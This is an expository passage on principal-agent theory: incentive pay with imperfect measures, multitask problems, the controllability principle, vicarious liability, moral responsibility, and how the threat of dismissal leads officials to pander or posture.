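In general, if μ is the effect of work on the measure relative to its value, and μ averages 1, the best bonus rate is

1/(1 + variance of μ).

This applies even to a manager who does not mind risk, although it looks like the formula for risk. A firm may therefore offer a weak incentive because it distrusts its measure, rather than to protect its employee from bad luck.

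Distortion can also reverse Prendergast's conclusion. If the Armenian manager can hide a failing project because accounting there is less standardized, paying by profit is least reliable where head office most needs the manager's judgement. Prendergast gives the example of surgeons judged on their patients' death rates, who may avoid risky cases. Colleagues would notice a surgeon avoiding a difficult appendectomy, but would find this much harder to detect in experimental surgery. If distortion grows quickly enough with uncertainty, firms should pay for results in familiar settings and supervise the work in unfamiliar ones.

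### Competition for the agent's attention

Working on one task usually makes another harder because people have limited time, although it did not in the example with sales and goodwill. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) built their theory around this problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. They began with a dispute over whether to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents preferred a fixed salary because they expected teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of the basic skills that the tests covered.

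The theory can support either side, depending on how the tasks compete. Suppose that each extra unit of effort on the measured task leads the teacher to take k units away from the unmeasured one. If a unit of each is worth 1 and the tests measure basic skills perfectly, the best bonus rate is

1 − k.

If k is ½, the school should reward basic skills at half their value. If k is 1, all the extra attention comes from the other task, and the school should pay no bonus. If the two kinds of teaching help each other, k is negative and the school should pay more than the full value of the basic skills, since the bonus also encourages the teaching that the school cannot measure.

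A fixed salary works here only because Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that employees enjoy working up to a point, or at least don't mind it, so they will do some work without a bonus and divide their time as the employer asks. Even a small bonus for one task gives them a reason to divide their time differently.

Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why contracts for home improvements rarely reward builders for finishing on time, although delays are common and a completion date is easy to verify. Homeowners also want careful work and helpful advice, which they cannot easily specify, and a builder in a hurry would skimp on both. Contracts for commercial buildings often reward punctuality because the construction is more standardized, so the buyer can specify the quality and check it.

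### Weak incentives and stricter rules

An employer that pays a fixed wage still has to stop its workers from spending the day on things other than their work. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that an employer can encourage a task either by rewarding it or by removing the alternatives, so rules against other activities can substitute for incentive pay.

Suppose an hour of an employee's work is worth $100 to the company. The employee also has private business, and spending t hours a week on it is worth 160t − 10t² dollars to them, so each further hour is worth less than the one before. If the company pays a commission of $80 for each hour's worth of work, the employee will spend four hours a week on the private business. Those hours are worth $480 to the employee and would have been worth $400 to the company, so the company should allow the private business and can recover some of the gain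 by paying a lower salary.

If the commission is only $20, the employee will spend seven hours on the private business. They are worth $630 to the employee, but the company loses $700 of work, so it should now forbid the business altogether. In this example, the company should allow it only if the commission is more than $40. (The calculation assumes that the company can ban the business but can't limit the hours, and that the employee would spend any banned hours on the company's work.)

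Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that "responsibility and authority should go hand in hand". By responsibility they mean a financial stake in the results, which is closer to accountability as defined earlier. An employee with a large stake can have more freedom, because the employee bears most of the loss from wasted time. Where performance is hard to measure, the stake has to be small and the rules strict. On this view, a bureaucracy's rigid rules may be a sensible response to work whose results nobody can measure well.

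Owning an asset can give the agent a stake in results that no measure captures. A fast-food franchisee who neglects upkeep bears the resulting loss in the restaurant's value, so the company can let the franchisee keep at least 90 percent of sales without much worry about neglect. The manager of a company-owned restaurant has no such stake, and a large bonus for this year's sales would encourage neglect. Holmstrom and Milgrom report that these managers typically got no explicit incentive pay based on sales or profit, even though the two kinds of restaurant were otherwise very similar.

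Holmstrom and Milgrom found further support in Anderson and Schmittlein's studies of the electronics industry. Firms were more likely to employ their own sales staff, instead of using independent agents, when each person's sales were hard to measure. The drawback of ownership is risk, as with the manager who rents the whole business from head office. They conclude that the agent should own the asset only if its value is fairly predictable and the agent doesn't mind risk too much.

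### Dividing the work

An employer can also put the measurable and unmeasurable tasks into separate jobs. A school could have one teacher for basic skills and another for creative writing. It could then pay the first according to test scores, since that teacher would have no creative writing lessons to neglect, and pay the second a fixed salary.

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, two identical workers divide a large number of small tasks. If the employer wants one to work harder than the other, it should give that worker stronger incentives and all the tasks that are easiest to measure. The other worker should get all the tasks that are hardest to measure.

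The model also implies that two people should never share responsibility for the same small task. Anyone whose pay depends on a task bears the risk of bad luck in it. If two people share the task, the employer has to compensate both of them for that risk. The employer can avoid this by dividing the tasks between them without changing how much either one works. This is an economic reason for the familiar rule that one person should be responsible for each piece of work.

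Two tasks can't be assigned to different people when they are aspects of one activity. A factory cannot have one worker make the parts quickly and another make the same parts well. But it can inspect the parts, and Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that factories that pay by the piece often check quality carefully. A head office that wants both sales and goodwill has a similar problem, because the manager affects both in the same conversation with a customer.

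### Judgement and the promise to pay

A supervisor can often see things that the official measure doesn't capture. Baker and colleagues describe Lincoln Electric, a welding equipment maker known for paying workers by the piece. In a typical year, about half of a worker's pay came from a bonus based on management's opinion of the worker's cooperation, innovation and dependability. Investment banks also used subjective bonuses, even for traders whose profits they could measure every day.

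An employer can refuse to pay a subjective bonus, because no court can verify whether a worker was cooperative. Like a promise not to overrule the manager, the promise of a bonus is believable only if breaking it would cost head office more than it would save. Suppose head office owes the manager $200,000, and a manager who trusts head office is worth $20,000 a year more to it than one who does not. If head office discounts future income at 5 percent a year, the trust is worth $20,000/0.05 = $400,000, so head office should pay. At 12 percent, the trust is worth only about $167,000, and head office does better to keep the money. Economists call an arrangement that depends on future dealings in this way a relational contract.

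Baker and colleagues write the condition as

V(b) ≥ rb,

where b is the bonus, V(b) is the yearly profit from a relationship with that bonus, and r is now the firm's discount rate. In their main example, a firm with a discount rate of 5 percent can credibly promise the ideal bonus. At 7 percent it can promise only about 89 percent of it. At 10 percent it cannot credibly promise any bonus. Offering a smaller one doesn't help, because the worker then makes less effort, and the relationship is no longer profitable enough to be worth protecting.

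The employer can combine a subjective bonus with a formal one based on the imperfect measure. A better measure can make this arrangement work worse. If the formal bonus works fairly well by itself, an employer that breaks its promise to pay the subjective bonus can rely on the formal one and lose little. The employee knows this, so they don't believe the promise.

A better formal measure could leave both sides worse off. Under the formula that Baker and colleagues derive, with a discount rate of 8 percent and the other values from their example, the employer can promise a subjective bonus of 0.56 when the variance of μ is 2. Together with a small formal bonus, this achieves about 87 percent of the attainable surplus before subtracting what the worker could earn elsewhere. If a better accounting system reduces the variance to 0.5, the employer cannot credibly promise any subjective bonus,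 and the formal bonus alone achieves only 67 percent.

This happens only if the formal bonus is good enough to keep the relationship going without trust. If it isn't, an employer that breaks its promise loses the worker. A better measure then makes the relationship more valuable, so the worker can believe a promise of a larger subjective bonus.

Some employers use judgement to correct the formal measure instead of adding a separate bonus. Head office might tell the manager that sales will count towards the bonus but not say how much, and give less credit for sales that it thinks came from pressuring customers. Baker and colleagues show that leaving such an agreement partly vague can be best. But a guaranteed minimum rate leaves less for the employer to withhold, so the best agreement usually combines a guaranteed rate with some discretion.

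In their main model, the supervisor judges performance correctly, and the only problem is the temptation to lie about it. They also consider supervisors who make mistakes, and find that the less accurate a supervisor's judgement, the more an employer should rely on formal bonuses rather than subjective ones. They leave supervisor bias for further work. A subjective bonus therefore requires the agent to trust both the principal's honesty and its judgement. That judgement is hardest to trust when the principal delegated the work because it did not understand it.

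## How limiting an agent's choices limits what it answers for

Most people would think it unfair to blame a manager for a decision that head office made. In the earlier example of the $60 million ceiling, head office was responsible for the part of the shortfall that the ceiling caused. Economists, accountants, lawyers and philosophers have each developed a version of this idea, but they disagree about how far a restriction excuses the agent. In experiments, people assign blame in ways that only partly match any of these versions.

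### What an outcome reveals about the agent

Suppose head office wants its manager to prepare a product launch carefully, but can see only whether the launch succeeds. The launch succeeds with probability 0.8 if the manager is careful and 0.5 if not. If head office starts with a 50 percent estimate that the manager was careful, it should raise that estimate to 62 percent after a success and lower it to 29 percent after a failure.

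Now suppose head office imposes a standard method that succeeds with probability 0.6 whatever the manager does. Careful and careless managers then succeed equally often, so head office learns nothing about the manager from the result, and its estimate of the chance that the manager is careful stays at 50 percent.

Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, showed that adding a fact to a contract can improve it if, and only if, the fact reveals something about the agent's conduct that the facts already in the contract do not. Economists call this the informativeness principle. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* cites a textbook that describes it as one of the few general results in the study of hidden action.

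The principle matters because basing pay on results is expensive when the agent dislikes risk. Suppose the manager's satisfaction from pay is the square root of the pay in thousands of dollars, being careful reduces satisfaction by 3 units, and the manager could get 7 units elsewhere. If head office could see whether the manager was careful, it would pay a fixed $100,000, since √100 − 3 = 7. Because it can't, it must pay enough more for success than for failure to give the manager 10 extra units of satisfaction, so that the additional 0.3 chance of success from being careful offsets the 3 units lost. The cheapest way to do this is to pay $144,000 after a success and $4,000 after a failure. This averages $116,000, which is $16,000 more than the fixed salary, and the difference compensates the manager for the risk.

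Under the imposed method, the manager has no reason to be careful and would accept a fixed $49,000. If head office still made success worth 10 units more to the manager than failure, it would have to pay $121,000 after a success and $1,000 after a failure, or $73,000 on average. The extra $24,000 would compensate the manager for bearing a risk that has no effect on the manager's conduct.

The contract for the careful manager is much harsher about failure than it is generous about success. Compared with the fixed $100,000, a success adds 2 units of satisfaction and a failure takes away 8. In a formula from Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, these amounts are proportional to

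1 − (probability of the result without care)/(probability of the result with care),

which is 0.375 for a success and −1.5 for a failure. Head office pays as if it were weighing evidence about the manager. Yet it has nothing to find out, because it designed the contract so that the manager would choose to be careful.

An agent may also be answerable for only part of an outcome. Suppose locking the doors makes a burglary less likely but does not affect how much a burglar takes. Holmstrom showed that the best insurance policy then charges the householder a fixed amount for any burglary and covers the rest of the loss, because the size of the loss adds no evidence about the locks beyond the fact that a burglary happened.

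A spending cap destroys evidence in the same way as an imposed method, but only in some markets. With a bias of $25 million, the best cap was $75 million, which constrains the manager in the half of all markets that warrant more than $50 million. Suppose a market warrants $80 million, and head office wants to know whether the manager studied it before investing. A manager who did no research would guess that the market warrants $50 million, and so would want to invest $75 million. A manager who had studied the market would want to invest $105 million, but the cap limits this manager to $75 million too. Even when head office later learns that the market warranted $80 million, it cannot tell from the investment whether the manager did the research.

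In a market that warrants $30 million, the diligent manager invests $55 million and the other invests $75 million, so head office can tell them apart. In half of all markets, therefore, the cap prevents head office from judging the manager's research by the size of the investment. Head office can still judge other conduct. If the manager bargains hard with the builders, $75 million buys a bigger warehouse, and head office can reward that.

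Head office can also look for other evidence. Holmstrom found that even casual supervision is useful if it costs nothing, and that a principal can save money by investigating only after a bad result, or at random. When head office imposes the method, it learns nothing about the manager from the result of the launch, but a surprise visit would show whether the manager was using the method.

### Judging managers on what they control

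Accountants have long taught the controllability principle. According to *Noncontrollable Costs and Responsibility Accounting* (1985), it is usually interpreted to mean that people should be evaluated only on outcomes they affect. On this interpretation, head office should ignore a rival's sales when it judges its own manager.

The informativeness principle implies the opposite. Suppose the manager sells $80 million worth of goods. The manager may have worked hard in a poor market or made little effort in a good one. If a rival in the same market also did well, the second explanation becomes more likely. If comparing the manager with the rival cuts the variance from 4 to 1, head office can raise the manager's share of profit from a fifth to a half, according to the last section's formula for the best share.

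Antle and Demski (1988), in *The Controllability Principle in Responsibility Accounting*, reconciled the two principles by redefining control. Under their definition, a manager controls a measure if the manager's conduct affects how likely it is to take each value, given everything else in the evaluation. The manager has no effect on the rival's sales. But given that the manager sold $80 million, weak sales by the rival are more likely if the manager worked hard, so head office should take the rival's sales into account.

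Even some measures that a manager influences fail this test. Suppose a research firm estimates the manager's sales, and head office already has the exact figure. Better work by the manager raises the estimate, but the estimate adds only the firm's errors to what head office already knows. In the lecture notes *Module 3*, Jiang (2025) uses a signal of this kind to show that basing pay on it would only expose the manager to more risk.

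Holmström's version of the controllability principle is that a firm should base pay on the most informative measure available, but he warns against applying even this rule mechanically. Removing the effect of oil prices from the measure used to pay oil executives would make it a better guide to their effort, but it would also distort their investment decisions, which should depend on oil prices. Comparing colleagues with each other can discourage them from cooperating. Antle and Demski's test also has exceptions. In *The Controllability Principle in Responsibility Accounting*, Arya, Glover and Radhakrishnan (2007) found that when several incentive problems interact, the best contract may ignore a measure that passes the test.

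Many companies hold managers accountable for far more than those managers control. Simons (2010) compared accountability with control in 102 field studies and found that accountability was wider in most cases. The two matched closely only in a small number of tasks and functions, where the aim was to make the most of an existing strategy. Simons calls the difference the "entrepreneurial gap" and suggests that top managers create it to encourage innovation. A manager who must satisfy customers without controlling the departments that serve them has to persuade other people or find a new way of doing things. Simons and Dávila (2021), in *How Top Managers Use the Entrepreneurial Gap to Drive Strategic Change*, followed the German company Henkel from 2008 to 2013 and reported that its senior managers deliberately created such a gap to carry out a new strategy.

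*The (un)controllability principle* (Zureich, 2023) proposes that people who concentrate on a goal ignore information that seems irrelevant to it, including information about factors they can't control. Basing part of their pay on those factors should make them consider that information. In an experiment, participants paid this way made better decisions despite weaker financial incentives. The improvement was larger when the uncontrollable factors were more informative.

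Goizueta Business School's *Managers’ performance measures and their work behavior* summarizes a survey of 432 managers. Those judged on measures they had less control over reported more stress but also more initiative. They interpreted their roles more flexibly and worked with colleagues on problems that none of them could solve alone. The survey cannot rule out that companies give such measures to managers who already work this way.

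All these benefits depend on the agent having some discretion. A manager who learns why a rival is doing better can use the information only if head office lets the manager change the plan. If head office imposes the method, holding the manager accountable for the result would cause stress without encouraging initiative.

Even when both sides accept the controllability principle, they may disagree about what the agent controlled. *Superior-Subordinate Divergence in Controllability Judgments* (Gay, Jackson and colleagues, 2024) reports four experiments that kept the actual degree of control constant. Subordinates consistently rated their control over bad results lower than their superiors did, and sometimes rated their control over good results higher. These disagreements reduced subordinates' trust, job satisfaction and intended effort. A written cap at least makes clear which amounts the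 manager could have chosen.

A strict interpretation of the principle can also remove important goals from an evaluation. Chua, Graaf and Kraus (2026), in *What Is This Thing Called Controllability?*, studied a performance measurement system for Swedish municipalities whose redesign moved between narrow and broad interpretations of control. The redesign eventually left the system unable to measure performance on complex environmental and social problems. According to the Stockholm School of Economics' *What is controllability in municipality governance?*, looser interpretations also caused problems because professionals felt accountable for things they could not control.

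### When an employer is liable for its workers

Suppose a driver making deliveries for a company carelessly hits a pedestrian. In Britain and the United States, the pedestrian can usually recover damages from the company if the driver is its employee, even if the company did nothing wrong. Lawyers call this vicarious liability. If the driver is an independent contractor, the pedestrian usually has a claim only against the driver.

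The traditional test is whether the company had the right to control how the driver worked. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, defines an employee for this purpose as an agent whose principal controls, or has the right to control, the manner and means of the work. A customer who tells a courier where and when to deliver a parcel specifies only a result, while a company that can also choose the driver's route, vehicle and speed controls the manner of the work.

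This resembles the economists' distinction between dictating methods and paying for results. Holmström notes that in the electronics industry studies from the last section, independent sales agents earned only commission and could sell other manufacturers' products, while employees earned fixed wages and could not. Courts consider some of the same facts, but to decide who must compensate an injured stranger.

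The test is whether the employer has the right to control its drivers, so it does not escape liability by failing to supervise them. It may also be liable for conduct it has forbidden. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a bus driver pulled across the road to block a rival's bus, although the company had expressly told its drivers not to obstruct other buses. The company was still liable because the driver was doing its work, even though he did it badly.

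Control is a poor test for experts, whose employers often cannot tell them how to do their jobs. In 1909 the English Court of Appeal held that a hospital was not liable for the negligence of professional staff during an operation, partly because it could not direct their professional work. By 1951 the same court was holding hospitals liable for the doctors they employed. Courts now also consider facts such as who supplies the equipment and whether the worker runs a separate business. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court held that Barclays Bank was not vicariously liable for alleged sexual assaults by a doctor who had examined job applicants for it, because the doctor ran his own business.

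A company that controls one part of another's business is not automatically liable for the rest. In *Kerl v. Dennis Rasmussen, Inc.* (2004), an employee of an Arby's restaurant had left work without permission and shot two people. The victims' side argued that Arby's, the franchisor, was liable for the restaurant owner's poor supervision. The Wisconsin Supreme Court held that a franchisor is vicariously liable only if it controls, or has the right to control, the part of the business that allegedly caused the harm. Arby's set standards for its restaurants but did not control how the owner supervised staff, so it was not liable.

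These rules give a company some reason to hire contractors for dangerous work and avoid telling them how to do it. The law partly counters this by sometimes making companies liable for harm their contractors cause, as with some especially dangerous activities. A company can also be liable for its own carelessness in choosing a contractor or in using any control it keeps.

Vicarious liability does not excuse the employee, so a restriction can make the principal answerable without making the agent less answerable. The pedestrian can still sue the driver, and obeying the company is generally no defence. The employer may also recover its losses from the employee. In *Lister v Romford Ice and Cold Storage* (1957), a driver had reversed a lorry into his father, who was working with him. The House of Lords held that the driver had to reimburse the company for the damages. British insurers, who had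 brought the claim in the company's name, later agreed not to bring such claims against employees unless there was collusion or wilful misconduct.

### Could the agent have avoided it?

Philosophers ask instead whether the agent deserves blame at all. Braham and van Hees, in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (2012), give three conditions for holding someone morally responsible for an outcome. The person must be able to plan and to tell right from wrong, their action must have contributed causally to the outcome, and they must have had a reasonable opportunity to avoid contributing to it.

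An action satisfies the second condition if it was a necessary part of some set of factors sufficient to produce the outcome, even if it wasn't decisive. Suppose all three members of a committee vote for a harmful plan that needs two votes. No member could have stopped the plan alone, but each vote was a necessary part of a pair that was enough to pass it. Each member could also have avoided contributing by voting against the plan.

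The third condition determines which mistakes the manager is responsible for under a cap. Suppose again that the manager's bias is $25 million and the cap is $75 million. In a market that warrants $90 million, the cap holds the manager to $75 million, which is $15 million too little. The manager is not responsible for this shortfall, because no permitted amount would have come closer. In a market that warrants $60 million, the cap again holds the manager to $75 million, which is now $15 million too much. The manager is responsible for this excess, because the cap also permitted investing $60 million.

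Frankfurt challenged the idea behind the third condition in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969). In his example, Jones is deciding whether to do something, while Black secretly waits to force him to do it if he seems likely to decide against it. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, and Black never interferes. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems fully responsible. Frankfurt concluded that being unable to do otherwise excuses people only if it is the sole reason they acted as they did.

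The same thing can happen under a cap. Suppose a builder's rival bribes the manager to invest only $75 million in the market that warrants $90 million, and the manager would have taken the bribe and invested the same amount without the cap. The cap made it impossible to invest enough, but the manager invested too little because of the bribe, so on Frankfurt's view the cap does not excuse the manager.

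Defenders of the third condition can reply that the manager is responsible for taking the bribe, which was avoidable, but not for the $15 million shortfall, which would have happened anyway. Widerker and others raised a similar objection to Frankfurt's own example. Black needs some sign of what Jones is about to decide. If the sign is completely reliable, the example seems to require that Jones's decision was already settled, which many defenders of the condition would say excuses Jones. Otherwise, Jones could still have decided differently. Both sides can agree that head office should dismiss the manager, but they may disagree about whether the manager should also pay for the lost profit.

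To apply Frankfurt's test, head office has to know why the manager chose $75 million, and it cannot tell this from the figure alone. It is therefore worth asking for an explanation even when the manager had no better option. If the manager had earlier requested $90 million in writing, that would be good evidence that the cap was the real reason.

### Who gets the blame

People do not always apply these tests when they decide whom to punish. In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) studied groups of four students in Zurich. The first player could divide 20 points equally, or give 9 each to the first and second players and 1 each to the other two. The first player could also leave the decision to the second, who then had to choose. One of the remaining players could then spend 1 point to take up to 7 points from the others.

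In one variation on this design, the first player could delegate only to a die, which gave the unequal split with probability 0.4. In another, the first player could delegate to the second player or choose the equal split, but could not choose the unequal split directly.

| Version | Who chose the unequal split | Points taken from first player | Points taken from second player |
|---|---|---|---|
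| Main version | First player | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| Main version | Second player | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| Delegation to a die | First player | 4.64 | 0.35 |
| Delegation to a die | Die | 2.98 | 0.68 |
| First player could not choose the unequal split | Second player | 1.53 | 2.85 |

In the main version, delegating removed more than two thirds of the first player's punishment. Many players seem to have expected this, since about 56 percent delegated when punishment was possible, compared with 17 percent when it was not. Delegating earned them 5.93 points on average, while choosing either split themselves earned less than 5. When people played the game ten times, the pattern of punishment stayed the same and delegation became more common.

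The results give some support to the idea that people should answer only for what they could have avoided. After an unequal split, a first player who delegated lost 1.31 points, compared with 0.75 for a second player who never had the decision. Bartling and Fischbacher point out that only the first player could have secured the equal split. The support is only partial, because by the same reasoning the second player should have lost nothing.

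Bartling and Fischbacher also proposed a numerical measure of responsibility, based on how much each player's move raised the probability of the unequal split. The measure uses what the punishers believed about other players, but players' actual choices give a rough idea of how it works. In the main version, the unequal split had a probability of about 0.39 before anyone moved. Delegating raised it to 0.40 and the second player's choice raised it to 1, so the first player was responsible for about 2 percent of the increase. In the version where the first player could not choose the unequal split directly, the same calculation gives 29 percent. Of the points actually taken from the two players, the first player lost 25 percent in the main version and 35 percent in the other. The measure correctly predicts which version was worse for the first player, but first players lost more than it implies.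 Overall, it explained punishment better than measures based on unequal outcomes or unkind intentions.

A follow-up experiment reduced the second player's power much further. If the first player delegated, the second could choose only between two unfair splits, so delegating ruled out a fair result. First players who delegated were still punished less, and earned more, than those who chose an unfair split directly. Second players were punished more when they chose between the unfair splits than when the first player had chosen one directly. This did not happen when the second player could only start a random draw between the two splits. A principal may therefore be able to shift blame by leaving an agent a choice that makes no real difference.

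Delegation may also make people behave worse. Bartling and Fischbacher cite an experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010) in which delegation led to more unfair outcomes. The proposed explanation was that people who delegated felt less responsible, and those they delegated to felt they were only carrying out orders.

These patterns of blame may depend on details of the game. In a later experiment by Bartling and others (2015), three people voted in turn on a split, and the person who cast the deciding vote received the most punishment. Kraus (2026), in *Responsibility Attribution Under Institutional Variation*, repeated that experiment with 270 participants, but made one of the splits the default and assigned some people's roles by their school grades. This time, the first person to vote for the unequal split received more punishment than the deciding voter. Neither experiment involved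 delegation, but they suggest that the exact figures from the Zurich experiment might not hold elsewhere.

Leaders outside the laboratory also use delegation to avoid blame. Mitchell, a political scientist, describes how the head of Volkswagen in America blamed a couple of software engineers for the device used to cheat emissions tests. A newspaper investigation later found that the engineers had sought approval from top management from the beginning. So a principal who fears blame has a reason to exaggerate how much freedom its agents had. To assign blame fairly, an outsider needs to know what the agents were allowed to do and what they told their superiors.

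### What a tightly constrained agent still answers for

Head office can still fairly hold a manager accountable for following a prescribed method, because it can check compliance directly and the manager can normally avoid breaking the rule. This accountability does not extend to every order. A driver whose employer orders them to take out a van with faulty brakes should refuse, and may be liable to anyone they injure if they obey.

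The manager can also report what happens, including when the prescribed method is failing for reasons that only someone on the spot can see. A manager on a fixed salary loses nothing directly by admitting this, but if pay depends on results, head office may have to reduce what the manager loses by reporting bad news. Jiang explains a result by Dye (1983) that shows how. In the earlier example, the manager got $144,000 for a successful launch and $4,000 for a failure. Suppose the manager privately learns beforehand whether the launch is going well, with a 95 percent chance of success, or badly, with a 20 percent chance. Head office can offer a fixed $16,000 to a manager who reports that it is going badly.

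That is just enough to make a manager with bad news willing to report it, because √16 is 4 and the gamble is also worth 0.2 × 12 + 0.8 × 2 = 4 units to them. A manager with good news would rather take the gamble, which is worth 11.5 units to them. The offer leaves the manager's reward for being careful unchanged. It also saves head office money, since a manager who kept quiet about a bad launch would cost it $32,000 on average. Head office may also learn of the trouble early enough to act.

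Finally, the manager can object to the restriction. Head office should give little weight to a bare complaint that the $75 million cap is too low, because a manager with a $25 million bias would complain in every market that warrants more than $50 million. Those markets warrant $75 million on average, which the cap already allows. The manager needs evidence that head office can check, such as signed orders that would justify investing $90 million. If head office has that evidence and still refuses to raise the cap, it is responsible for the shortfall.

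## When the threat of dismissal improves or distorts decisions

A principal that cannot measure results well or prescribe a method can still dismiss an agent whose decisions it dislikes. Voters have little power over politicians beyond this; they cannot, for example, pay a president a bonus. Economists have therefore studied the threat of dismissal mainly through elections, although much of what they found also applies to managers and appointed officials.

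The threat of dismissal can improve decisions in two ways. It disciplines officials, because an official who would rather favour a friend's company may serve the public instead to keep the job. It also allows selection, because voters can replace an official whose decisions suggest the wrong aims or poor judgement. Both benefits require voters to tell good decisions from bad ones, but voters often delegate decisions because they can't do this.

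### Popular decisions and right decisions

In *The Politician and the Judge*, Maskin and Tirole (2004) built a simple model of this problem. An official makes one decision before an election and another after it. Each decision has two options, and only one is right for the public. The public knows only which option is more likely to be right. This popular option is right with probability p. The official knows which option is right, and shares the public's aims with probability c. An official with different aims always prefers the wrong option.

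Suppose first that an official cares more about staying in office than about getting their way on the first decision. They will pander, choosing the popular option regardless of what they know about it. Voters have a reason to reward officials who choose the popular option. Suppose p is 0.6 and c is 0.75. If officials simply did what they wanted, one who chose the popular option would share the public's aims with probability 0.82, and one who chose the unpopular option would share them with probability 0.67. Voters would do better to replace the second official, since a new one would share their aims with probability 0.75.

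An official who panders is right 60 percent of the time. An official whom voters cannot dismiss follows their own view and is right 75 percent of the time. If only 55 percent of officials shared the public's aims, the panderer would do better on the first decision, but a referendum would do just as well. After the election, neither official faces dismissal, so both follow their own views. Maskin and Tirole conclude that an elected official who panders is never the best choice, because either a referendum on both decisions or an official whom voters cannot dismiss will do better.

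| Who decides | Expected right decisions out of two, c = 0.75 | Expected right decisions out of two, c = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| The public, by referendum | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| A protected official | 1.50 | 1.10 |
| An elected official who panders | 1.35 | 1.15 |
| An elected official who does not pander | 1.54 | 1.15 |

The last row covers officials who care more about the decision than about their jobs. Before the election, they act as a protected official would, so the threat of dismissal does not discipline them, but the power to dismiss still helps voters select officials who share the public's aims. With c at 0.75, the chance that the second decision is right rises from 75 to 79 percent. The gain is small because two thirds of the officials whom voters dismiss share the public's aims and made an unpopular decision because it was right.

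Officials are more likely to put the right decision ahead of keeping their job when the stakes are high, as with going to war. Maskin and Tirole therefore suggest that either the public or elected politicians should usually make the most important decisions. Technical decisions are different, because the official may have to do research to find out which option is right. Suppose an official values keeping the job 80 percent as much as making the choice they want. They would not pander if they already knew the right answer. But research benefits them only when it shows that the unpopular option is right, and they then lose the job by choosing it. For an official who shares the public's aims, the threat of dismissal reduces the value of research by four fifths, so many officials won't do it.

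### When the public finds out in time

The threat of dismissal works much better if voters can learn before the election whether the decision was right. Suppose they have a chance q of learning this, and the official values keeping the job twice as much as choosing the right option. If the official knows that the unpopular option is right, choosing it saves their job only if voters learn the truth, while choosing the popular option saves it only if they don't. The official does better by pandering only if q is below a quarter.

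If q is above a half, even officials with different aims can do best by choosing the right option, because a wrong choice is too likely to get them dismissed. The first decision is then always right, so the public can expect 1.75 right decisions out of two when c is 0.75. People usually hope elections will discipline officials in this way, but voters then cannot select good officials over bad ones, because both behave the same.

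For intermediate values of q, officials who share the public's aims follow their own view. Those with different aims sometimes choose the popular option when it is right, and the first decision is right 80 percent of the time.

Governments can raise q by paying for evaluations of decisions, like those the US Government Accountability Office does for Congress. Maskin and Tirole tentatively suggest that such evaluators are usually unelected because an elected evaluator might also pander, and so would rarely expose a politician who had pandered.

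In the model, protected officials are preferable when the public knows little about the question, research is costly and results are slow to appear. They are also preferable when the majority might do serious harm to a minority, because an official who must please the majority will side with it even if the minority stands to lose far more than the majority would gain. Maskin and Tirole interpret the US Constitution partly in this way, since it moves a dispute from elected politicians to judges with life tenure when someone's constitutional rights are at stake.

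Protected officials should, however, have less discretion than elected ones. Suppose a right decision is worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0, and keeping an existing policy is worth 0.76 for certain. A protected official would average 0.75, so the government should keep the policy rather than let that official decide. An elected official who does not pander would average 0.77 over the two decisions, because voters can use the first to decide whom to keep. This fits the practice of letting legislatures choose their own subjects while requiring courts to wait for cases and decide them under existing law.

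### Over-accountability

Gersen and Stephenson's *Over-Accountability* (2014) defines an agent as over-accountable when the threat of dismissal, or the hope of reward, makes the agent less likely to act in the principal's interest. This can happen even when neither party is foolish, because the agent does what the principal expects a good agent to do, which may not be the right thing.

In their example, the US Secretary of Transportation must decide whether to require rear-facing cameras in new cars. The cameras are equally likely to be worth the cost or not, and the Secretary knows which but the President does not. The Secretary is equally likely to be public-spirited or under the car industry's influence, and a Secretary under the industry's influence never requires cameras. If a public-spirited Secretary always did the right thing, the decision would be right 75 percent of the time. But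 a President who saw the Secretary require cameras would then know that the Secretary was public-spirited, while a President who saw the Secretary not require them would think there was only a one-in-three chance of that. A public-spirited Secretary who cares enough about keeping the job will therefore always require cameras, and the decision will be right only half the time.

The President still benefits, because the decision now shows exactly which kind of Secretary is in office. Suppose the President replaces a Secretary who sides with the industry, and whoever then holds the job makes later decisions without fear of dismissal. Each later decision is right 87.5 percent of the time instead of 75 percent. Two such decisions make up for the damage done by the first, and with more than two the President is better off than with a protected Secretary. A distorted decision can therefore be a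 useful test if the stakes are low and the official will serve for a long time.

Officials may also want to look competent. Suppose regulation is the right policy 60 percent of the time. Half of politicians are experts who always know the right policy, and the rest get advice that is right 75 percent of the time. If all politicians did what they thought best, experts would regulate 60 percent of the time and the others 55 percent. Voters would start with a 50 percent estimate that a politician was an expert, then raise it to 52 percent if the politician regulated and lower it to 47 percent if not. When an ordinary politician is advised not to regulate, the advice is right two times in three, but the politician may regulate anyway to look like an expert.

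Gersen and Stephenson describe several other distortions of this kind. Officials may posture, taking bold action because voters associate boldness with expertise. They may persist with a failing policy because changing it would suggest that they were wrong to adopt it. They may also be too harsh on an unpopular group, or too generous to a sympathetic one, to avoid seeming biased. Pandering and posturing are nearly opposites, so together they could explain almost any bad decision. To test the theory, one has to know beforehand which action would impress the principal.

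The obvious remedy is to weaken the threat of dismissal. A legislature can give the decision to a court or an independent agency, lengthen terms of office, or limit officials to one term so that they need not worry about re-election. It can also give an official many responsibilities, so that no single decision much affects whether the official keeps the job. Each of these measures also weakens discipline or selection, and Gersen and Stephenson accept that the best response is sometimes to do nothing.

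Another remedy is to add an independent overseer that gives an honest opinion of each decision, which makes a good decision more likely to help the official's reputation. Giving the overseer a veto can stop bad decisions, but may make its opinion less informative. Suppose a president nationalizes an industry, the decision has an 80 percent chance of being right, and an overseer's own analysis is right 60 percent of the time. If the overseer is a newspaper and publishes a critical opinion, readers should lower their estimate from 80 to 73 percent. A court that reaches the same conclusion and wants the best outcome should still uphold the decision, because it is probably right. The court would uphold the decision whatever its analysis showed, so the public would learn nothing from the ruling.

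### Seeing the decision and seeing the result

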